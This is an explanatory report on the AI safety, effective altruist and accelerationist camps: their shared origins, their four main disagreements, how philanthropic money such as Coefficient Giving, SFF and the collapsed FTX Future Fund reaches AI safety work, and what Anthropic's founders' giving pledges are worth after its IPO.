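# Effective altruists, AI safety organisations, their funders and the accelerationists: money, status and shifting alliances

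## The groups, their common origins and what they disagree about

Effective altruism, the AI safety community and the accelerationists are overlapping circles of people, many of them in or near the technology industry, who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance and who should set the rules for it. Their dispute reached a wide public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by September 2026 US officials had joined in. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collects several official attacks, including a Department of War post from that month saying "Americanism, not effective altruism." Yet the camps share a good deal of history. Some of their founders read the same mailing list in the 1990s, and the investor Peter Thiel, whose views are now closer to the accelerationists', paid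 for the early work of the accelerationists' best-known opponent.

### Who the groups are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good, and then to act on the answer. Nolan and Forlini trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Extreme poverty was the first concern and remains a central one. Over the following decade many leading members came to give more weight to animals and to people not yet born, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to human survival this century, according to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which takes money from Coefficient Giving, a funder on one side of this dispute.)

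The best figures on who effective altruists are come from a survey run by researchers inside the movement. In the 2024 round, 68.8% of respondents were men and 26.3% women, the average age was 32.4, and 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right, fewer than the 7.3% who chose "libertarian". The 2,078 respondents were volunteers, and nobody can check how well they represent the movement because its true make-up is unknown. The organisers suspect that less involved members answered less often. The number of people answering the question on gender also fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a shift between the two rounds may only reflect who stopped replying. Still, the gap between left and right is too wide for any likely sampling error to reverse.

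Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, though many effective altruists reject it, or accept it and still give to malaria charities.

The rationalist community centres on LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better and avoid cognitive biases. Much of the early writing on AI risk appeared there. Yudkowsky had earlier founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

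The AI safety community is wider than either group and includes the researchers, nonprofits, policy groups and company staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some members are pause advocates, who want frontier development halted until someone can show it is safe, while others work at the companies developing frontier AI. After ChatGPT's release, prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the community their support, and Justen writes that its worries have spread from extinction to job loss and concentrated power. The safety donors are the people and foundations that fund this work, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. The most influential is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

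Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. Their online movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), started on Twitter in 2022, and its name plays on "effective altruism". Techno-optimism is the broader belief that technology and markets are the main source of human progress, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out in a 2023 manifesto. Techno-optimists don't necessarily oppose safety rules, and many people who fear AI are optimistic about every other technology. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a variant called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies. Buterin doesn't fit neatly into either camp, and *Transparency and Financials*, published by the AI safety organisation MIRI, lists him among its major donors. Accelerationists often call their opponents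 "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists), usually as insults.

### Common origins

The shared history starts with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In the mid-1990s its enthusiasts gathered on a mailing list called the Extropians. Justen names three subscribers who later became important: Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*; and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They were not worried about going too fast. Around 1998 Yudkowsky declared that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible", a view similar to that of e/acc accounts in 2023. The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than humans take over the work of progress.

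The institute began in the same spirit. Its early output included a text called "The Plan to Singularity" and a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The change of mind was gradual. In 2001 Yudkowsky published "Creating Friendly AI", on how to design a benevolent machine, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

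Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began funding the institute in 2005, while this turn was under way, and the next year he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The institute's donor list, MIRI's *Top Contributors*, includes the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor of $1,627,000. Yudkowsky, who has done the most to warn of extinction from AI, also helped DeepMind, a leading AI company, get started. At a party after the 2010 summit he introduced Thiel to its co-founders Legg and Demis Hassabis, and within weeks Thiel had made the first major investment in the company. Hagey (2025) says in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky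 played a large part in shaping Thiel's early bets on AI.

Effective altruists came to the subject later, and with doubts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a sharp critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and his organisation did not make AI risk an official focus until 2016. Between those years, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked to improve its relations with the young EA movement, according to Timelines Wiki. He later ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Geography also helped. The reporter Martin Kaste, who visited Berkeley for *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, found a cluster of people near the university campus working on AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI human values.

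By then Thiel had turned against Yudkowsky, his former grantee. In a lecture in September 2025 he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel's old donations are good evidence of where the movement came from, but not of any influence he has over it now.

### One family or several?

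Two critics of these movements, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, have made the fullest attempt to treat them as a single thing. Gebru is a computer scientist who studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020, and she now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order the ideas appeared. Extropianism and cosmism are varieties of transhumanism that emphasise settling space and creating new kinds of mind, and singularitarianism is the expectation that the Singularity will bring this about.

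In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres argues that each ideology grew out of earlier ones and that the same people often shaped several. In Torres's account, they all point to one future, in which "posthumans" live indefinitely and spread through the galaxy, far outnumbering everyone alive today. Bostrom has put the possible total at 10^58 digital people. The most direct way to that future is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what a human mind can. "Doomers" and accelerationists therefore want the same future but disagree about whether building AGI will end in disaster. Torres objects that a future of such enormous value could seem to justify almost any sacrifice by people living now. Torres also links the ideologies to eugenics, because early transhumanists included leading eugenicists such as Julian Huxley,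 and finds the same preoccupation with intelligence and breeding in later writers, including Bostrom. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the academic paper, whose title puts eugenics first.

Andreessen took up the label with apparent relish and for a while had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that came out of effective altruist circles. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that most people would find odd: that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get strange soon, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But they reach opposite conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people. Brennan says a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, but would be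 wrong to think they wanted the same laws. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without any interest in living forever or settling space.

Brennan is right about policy, and the best evidence is Torres's own position. Torres criticises TESCREAL but supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than Yudkowsky's is to Andreessen's. Torres's definition is also loose. Torres counts anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList, which would include an effective altruist who accepts longtermism and finds transhumanism absurd. The TESCREAL argument holds up well as intellectual history, because the mailing lists, the summit and the donor records all support it, but it is a poor way to predict who will back which bill.

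Brennan's reply doesn't answer a narrower version of the complaint. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in late 2023, the technology critic Molly White observed that both movements thought very powerful AI was imminent, and that talk of either apocalypse or utopia drew attention away from underpaid data workers and biased algorithms. Her claim is about what gets discussed, so it can be true even if the two camps agree on no policy.

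### More than two sides

White also objected to treating the AI debate as two-sided when it already had "far more than two sides". She wanted people in the field usually called AI ethics to be heard. They work on existing harms, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say tension between this group and the AI safety community had been building for several years before open letters and press coverage made it conspicuous. Many in AI ethics sound like accelerationists when they discuss extinction, but like the safety groups when they discuss regulation.

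*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay from the rationalist web, divides the debate into "doomers", "boosters" and "realists" (roughly, the ethics camp) and points out that on almost every important issue two of them agree against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI carries serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely fast and that something like AGI may be near. An outsider who hears two of them agreeing can easily mistake them for allies.

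Even three groups are too few, because Justen splits the AI safety community in two. People around Yudkowsky tend to regard the AI company Anthropic as hypocritical, while people around Open Philanthropy are more inclined to see it as the cautious actor the field needs. Justen also finds two rival groups on the American right. The "Tech Right", whose best-known figures are Andreessen and President Trump's adviser David Sacks, absorbed much of e/acc as fewer people used that name. Populists such as Steve Bannon distrust the technology companies on principle. Senator Josh Hawley also belongs to this populist wing. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists its fears as lost jobs, vast power in the hands of a tiny elite, and damage to families and children.

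Populist anger about AI extends beyond Washington. In June 2026 Qureshi interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about it for a podcast that also runs on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Sun tracks "AI populists" who see the technology as another way for corporate elites to gather power, a view that doesn't depend on a theory about superintelligence. They mostly express it by protesting and voting against data centres. A few cases have turned violent, including a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house.

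### Four separate questions

There are too many sides to divide usefully into "for AI" and "against AI". They disagree mostly about four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The groups disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky holds that an AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, while Andreessen puts the chance very low. Much of the safety community falls in between and is motivated by a risk well short of certainty. Concern has now spread beyond these circles. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another, so the poll is better evidence of public mood than of anyone's estimate.

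Accelerationists count the patients whom AI might have cured had it arrived sooner, and Andreessen treats slowing down as morally close to killing them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If using that year to prepare cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation, so delay would be slightly better. With half that safety gain, delay would be worse. Nobody knows either figure. Longtermists, who also count future generations, can justify delay for a much smaller gain in safety, so Brennan goes a little too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". But if delay doesn't improve safety at all, say because a less careful rival gets there first, even a longtermist has no reason to wait.

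People who agree on both of those points can still disagree about who should control AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. MIRI wants international coordination and an "off switch". Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets. DAIR wants communities that bear the harms to have a say in what gets built, including the right to refuse it. One text per camp is a small sample, and MIRI represents the strictest end of AI safety; people nearer to Coefficient Giving often hope that a careful company will stay at the frontier. People in nearly every camp fear concentrated power. Accelerationists expect safety rules to give control to governments and a few large firms, while many safety advocates expect the same firms to gain control without such rules.

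The groups also disagree about whether government can regulate AI well, and a person's position on this may depend less on their view of the technology than on their view of the state. Accelerationists warn of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely could still share that worry. Critical scholars mostly favour regulation, though Oldenburg and Papyshev also find some who think the harms are too deep-rooted for reform to fix. The populist right wants limits on children's use of chatbots and on the building of data centres, but is vaguer about protecting jobs, where the obvious remedies involve more government than Republicans usually like.

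## How philanthropic money reaches AI safety work

Most nonprofits that study AI risk or campaign for rules on AI have little to sell, so they depend on donations. A few very rich people give most of the money, and they rarely choose the recipients alone. Some let a grantmaker's staff decide where the money goes. Others have an adviser investigate projects and recommend grants for them to approve.

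### From donor to finished work

Grants can take years to produce AI safety work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $250,000 to some students connected with Stanford University who were planning, as a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes how it grew from a first cohort of five fellows, with no permanent full-time staff, to several cohorts a year of around 100 people. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but some of them would have entered the field anyway, so the figure overstates what the grants achieved. Many alumni work for AI companies or governments, which pay for their research after donors have paid for their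 training.

Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $1 million a year. Its *Grantmaking* describes how it selects projects to recommend to them. Staff start from a longlist of projects that they and their network of experts find promising. They ask what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are and how the project might fail, then investigate further to settle the budget and any open questions. If at least two staff members then consider the project exceptional, Longview sends the donor a written report, which includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its results. The donor pays the recipient directly or through one of Longview's funds. Longview checks in regularly afterwards and investigates again before recommending a renewal.

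The terms of a grant can matter almost as much as its size. Unlike money for a named project, "general support" lets an organisation change its plans. A grant lasting two or three years lets it hire people. Some donors also promise to pay only if others do, which gives the recipient a reason to look for new supporters.

### How the main channels choose

Coefficient Giving relies on its programme staff to find projects, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, describes three ways they do this. They respond to applications, often reshaping them, and they renew earlier grants, preferring to expand the best performers. Increasingly, they also decide what the field lacks, recruit a founder and help start the organisation. A new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

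These decisions have become much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after the first conversation. It committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also urged existing grantees to ask for more. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. The staff say they are hurrying because they think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. A slow, careful process could then finish too late to be useful, but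 if the forecast is wrong, Coefficient will have built large organisations with little scrutiny.

Coefficient changed its name in November 2025 to show that it no longer worked for one family. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became independent in 2017. Even so, Coefficient Giving says in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it operated for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". When it changed its name, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join, and it invited anyone looking to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025.

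Open Philanthropy's renaming as Coefficient Giving changed less in AI safety than in other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given mostly to global health. In AI safety, Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, because many grantees want visibly separate funders. It still expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026.

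The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads its funding decisions among people with different views. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes its procedure, the S-Process (for "simulation"). Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. For each applicant, an evaluator entered a curve estimating how much good the next dollar would do, which normally falls as the applicant receives more. Tallinn entered similar curves for the evaluators, based on how far he wanted to defer to each. The evaluators argued and revised their curves while software simulated the resulting grants, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

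Under this system a project can do well by winning over a minority of evaluators. SFF divided them into a main group of six and two groups of three, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. The evaluators recommended $1,014,000 for the research group Principles of Intelligence, with $1,002,000 coming from the freedom group and only $12,000 from the main group. A funder that looked for consensus would probably have given Principles of Intelligence much less, or nothing.

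Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) need more patience than applicants to Coefficient. They normally have to win a "Speculation Grant" first, a quick advance that a trusted individual can approve. The full round then takes six to eight months. Past recipients must apply again each time, usually to different evaluators, and SFF warns them that an earlier grant doesn't guarantee another.

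In 2026 the S-Process became available to a wider range of donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform of that name, on which donors who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if one donor brings $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a project to have at least $100,000, the larger donor pays $66,667 of that and the smaller $33,333. If only the smaller donor wants the project to have $150,000, that donor pays the other $50,000. This removes the incentive to wait for someone else to pay first, a common problem when several funders like the same charity. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Moskovitz was expected to add about $5 million.

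The Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made much smaller grants. From 2017 it made more than 820, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average was a little over $40,000. Many went to individuals or to projects without an organisation yet. The fund managers mostly did research or ran organisations and assessed grants part-time, on the theory that people close to the work judge it better. In August 2026 they decided to close the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote that other funders had since entered the field and that the managers had more valuable things to do. Grants to individuals, companies and advocacy projects had also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre. About a quarter of the remaining $3.7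 million will go towards starting a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will have full-time staff and typically make grants below $150,000.

Longview is also closing its public fund, which more than 2,000 donors have used, because it thinks it is better at advising major donors. Members of the public can still give to the Transformative AI Fund or to a fund run by Giving What We Can, but their donations are now very small compared with those of major donors. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, about three times what the public fund had granted in four years.

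The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is unusually independent because of a single gift. In 2021 Buterin gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. FLI's tax filing valued the donation at about $665 million, but FLI probably received less, because selling so much of a thinly traded coin pushes down its price. FLI makes grants through open calls with outside reviewers, as it did in 2015 when it funded 37 research teams with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. It also campaigns in its own name, and Buterin's gift lets it do so without needing Coefficient or anyone else to renew its funding.

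### The largest donor's share

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists yearly sums for the main philanthropic channels. Many of these sums are estimates from public information, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
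| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

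Coefficient puts its 2025 commitments at $351 million, which would make its share 70%. Nearly all of that money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, so they probably supplied around two-thirds of the year's total. The expected fall to 56% in 2026 depends on two uncertain estimates. The one for Longview doubles its total for the first half of the year. The other is for the OpenAI Foundation, which gets its wealth from a large stake in OpenAI and had only just begun giving. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%. Coefficient's own total is also hard to predict. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it then committed $352 million in August alone.

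The table leaves out FLI. If FLI spent $50 million in 2025, an illustrative figure, Coefficient's share would drop from 72% to 66%. A broader definition of AI safety could change the share more. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as on AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024, or 22–37% of that. The bulletin covers a narrower set of funders, mostly in or near effective altruism, and Coefficient clearly dominates that set.

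These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies also pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers set up with philanthropic partners in 2023. Including all this spending would make Moskovitz and Tuna look much less dominant. But the share of philanthropic money is the better guide to who pays for independent criticism, because a company's safety staff can't easily campaign against their employer and civil servants can't easily campaign at all.

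### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second donor on Coefficient's scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, a young effective altruist, had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In February, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects that might improve the long-run future. The fund said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, previously of Open Philanthropy, led its small team, which MacAskill advised.

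The team wanted to spend quickly and to find people whom existing funders had missed. It held an open call for applications and gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets from which they could recommend grants. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September its published commitments had passed $160 million. AI safety was one of several causes, along with preventing pandemics and building up effective altruism. These totals included promises as well as payments, and some grantees hired staff or left jobs before the money arrived.

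In early November 2022, a report on the finances of FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, alarmed FTX's customers, who rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using their money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

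Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. When an insolvent company goes bankrupt in the United States, its administrators can often recover payments it made in the previous two years, even from people who knew nothing of any wrongdoing. This is called a clawback. A supplier can argue that it gave goods or services in exchange, but a charity usually can't because the money was a gift. A grantee could therefore owe money it had spent on salaries months before.

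Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several leading effective altruist groups, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. In 2023 the administrators also went to court for records from the Center for AI Safety, another research and advocacy group, which had received $6.5 million. The administrators had a good case for pursuing the money, because it belonged to customers who had lost their savings. (They also sold FTX's stake in Anthropic to help repay creditors.)

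Unpaid grantees had to find new money or stop. Open Philanthropy invited some of them to apply for help, but it also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much more selective it needed to be. The collapse had removed the main alternative to Open Philanthropy and created a queue of orphaned projects at its door. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that organisations hoping for a new wave of donations in 2026 still had FTX very much in mind. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

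### What dependence on one donor does

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under the organisation's old name, conceded that Coefficient and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding and that other donors could correct Coefficient's blind spots. In one recent example, Coefficient was slow to notice that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it raised its giving there from $46 million to $157 million only in 2025. When a funder of ordinary size misses an opportunity, another can take it up, but the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which had been paying for some of this work, had around $10 million a year and could do only a fraction of what Coefficient later did.

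Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It also says that Open Philanthropy had judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner would behave, to be below its standard. A smaller donor can help in such cases. SFF recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. It also recommended $244,000 for a network of agent foundations researchers. SFF's whole budget is less than a tenth of Coefficient's AI giving, so it can fund only a few of the projects that Coefficient turns down.

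A policy group's funding sources affect whether people listen to it. A conservative think tank is more persuasive if its donors are conservative, and a European one if its donors are European. Many grantees therefore want Good Ventures to provide less than half their income. If a group sets the limit at half, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. GiveWell (2017) sets a stricter limit, capping support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses, so it needs four dollars from other sources for every dollar it takes from them.

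This is one reason Coefficient believes it can usually offer new donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as what Good Ventures would fund with its next dollar. The estimate is somewhat suspect because Coefficient made it itself while trying to attract donors. But new donors do seem to have more cost-effective opportunities, since they can fund work that Good Ventures won't and can also release matching money.

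An organisation that relies on one funder to renew its grant may also avoid saying things that would offend that funder. Good evidence of such self-censorship is scarce, because people who keep quiet leave little trace. Refusals of funding are easier to see, but the reasons for them are also hard to establish. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of denying the group money to serve Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient might equally have thought the group ineffective. Whatever the reason, a group that Coefficient rejects has few other places to ask for a comparable sum.

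Defenders of this concentration usually reply that hardly anyone else was willing to pay. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when most philanthropists had never considered the subject. Parikh recalls few other funders even in 2017. This seems a fair defence of how the concentration arose. Without Moskovitz and Tuna, the field would probably have been much smaller, and it might not have been more diverse. The only other donor who offered money on a similar scale was found to be spending stolen deposits.

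That defence is weaker in 2026. According to Coefficient's recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity. Coefficient now thinks the shortage is of people who can choose grants and found organisations. One commenter, a former SFF evaluator, doubted this and asked why Coefficient couldn't do as SFF does, bringing in evaluators for a month or two and moving millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. A Coefficient employee replied that some of those groups were deliberately holding out for other donors, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Creating new organisations also takes far more time than answering applications. These answers are reasonable, although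 the first describes a problem that results from funding being so concentrated.

More donors will not necessarily mean more independent judgement. Coefficient already advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and if the newly rich follow its recommendations, the same few dozen people will direct a larger sum. Giving through other channels only partly solves this, because the field is small. Two of SFF's main-group evaluators in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI, which received a recommendation of $1.6 million, though nearly all of it came from the freedom group, which neither of them sat on. Soares and Yudkowsky are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, along with Habryka, who runs it. Donors who want a view from outside that circle can bring their own evaluator to the platform.

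## When safety donors own shares in AI companies

Several of the largest donors to AI safety own, or once owned, shares in the companies that safety groups try to hold to account. The amount these donors can give rises and falls with the share price, so a scandal or a strict law that lowers the price also leaves them with less to give. This mattered little while most of the field's money came from a Facebook fortune. It has mattered much more since Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, because the company's founders have promised most of their wealth to charity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's grants also depend on a share price.

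### From a board seat to a shareholding

The first big tie between a safety donor and a leading AI company involved no shares. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and less from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. This was a conflict of interest, but not a financial one, because Open Philanthropy had no stake to sell if OpenAI became valuable.

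Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Anthropic was a company from the start, so backing it meant buying shares. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The usual argument for such an investment is that a careful investor takes the place of a careless one, gets a hearing from the founders and can spend any profit on safety.

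What became of Tallinn's stake is hard to trace. A US company going public must name its directors, its top executives, anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares and anyone selling shares in the offering. Later funding rounds have probably diluted Tallinn's stake below 5%, so the company may not have to name him.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given up their shares in Anthropic. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites a spokesperson who said that the couple had moved them to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The transfer removes the suspicion that Moskovitz favours Anthropic to get richer, but he still has a charitable interest in its success unless the nonprofit has sold the shares. If it has kept them, it can give away more when Anthropic does well. The spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit, and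 outsiders can't tell whether it has sold the shares or whether it funds any AI safety work.

FTX was the largest of the early investors with links to effective altruism. It paid about $500 million for a stake in Anthropic that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8%. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to institutional investors in 2024, about two-thirds of them for $884 million, which Augment gives as the price of the whole stake, and the rest for roughly $450 million. If FTX had survived and later funding rounds had diluted its stake to 2%, the stake would have been worth about $30 billion at the IPO. The Future Fund might then have become the largest funder of AI safety while depending heavily on one AI company.

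### What the founders' pledges are worth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Transformer worked out in March 2026 what this might mean. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Forbes had estimated that each founder held about 1.8%, which would be worth $6.84 billion. Eighty per cent of that is $5.47 billion, and seven such pledges come to $38.3 billion. (Transformer rounded along the way and got $37.8 billion.)

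In October Anthropic published the founders' actual share counts in its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before going public. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each founder, about 1.4% of the company, and 1.69 billion for all seven. Investors in the latest private round had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which values the whole company at about $1 trillion. At that price the founders' stakes were worth $99.3 billion and their pledges $79.4 billion, the same result as in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Each founder's percentage was lower than Forbes had estimated, but the company's value had grown 2.6 times, so the value of the pledges had roughly doubled.

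Three weeks later Anthropic sold its shares at $83. The last two rows of the table combine the October share counts with the market prices from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Date and basis | Seven founders' shares, $ billion | 80% of them, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2026, 1.8% each of $380 billion | 47.9 | 38.3 |
| October 2026, latest private price of $58.90 | 99.3 | 79.4 |
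| 18 November 2026, IPO price of $83 | 139.9 | 111.9 |
| 23 November 2026, closing price of $87.64 | 147.7 | 118.2 |

These values are slightly too high because the counts include some options that the founders would have to pay to exercise. They also leave out Benjamin Mann, whose stake Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Transformer calls him a co-founder, but Anthropic does not count him among the seven.

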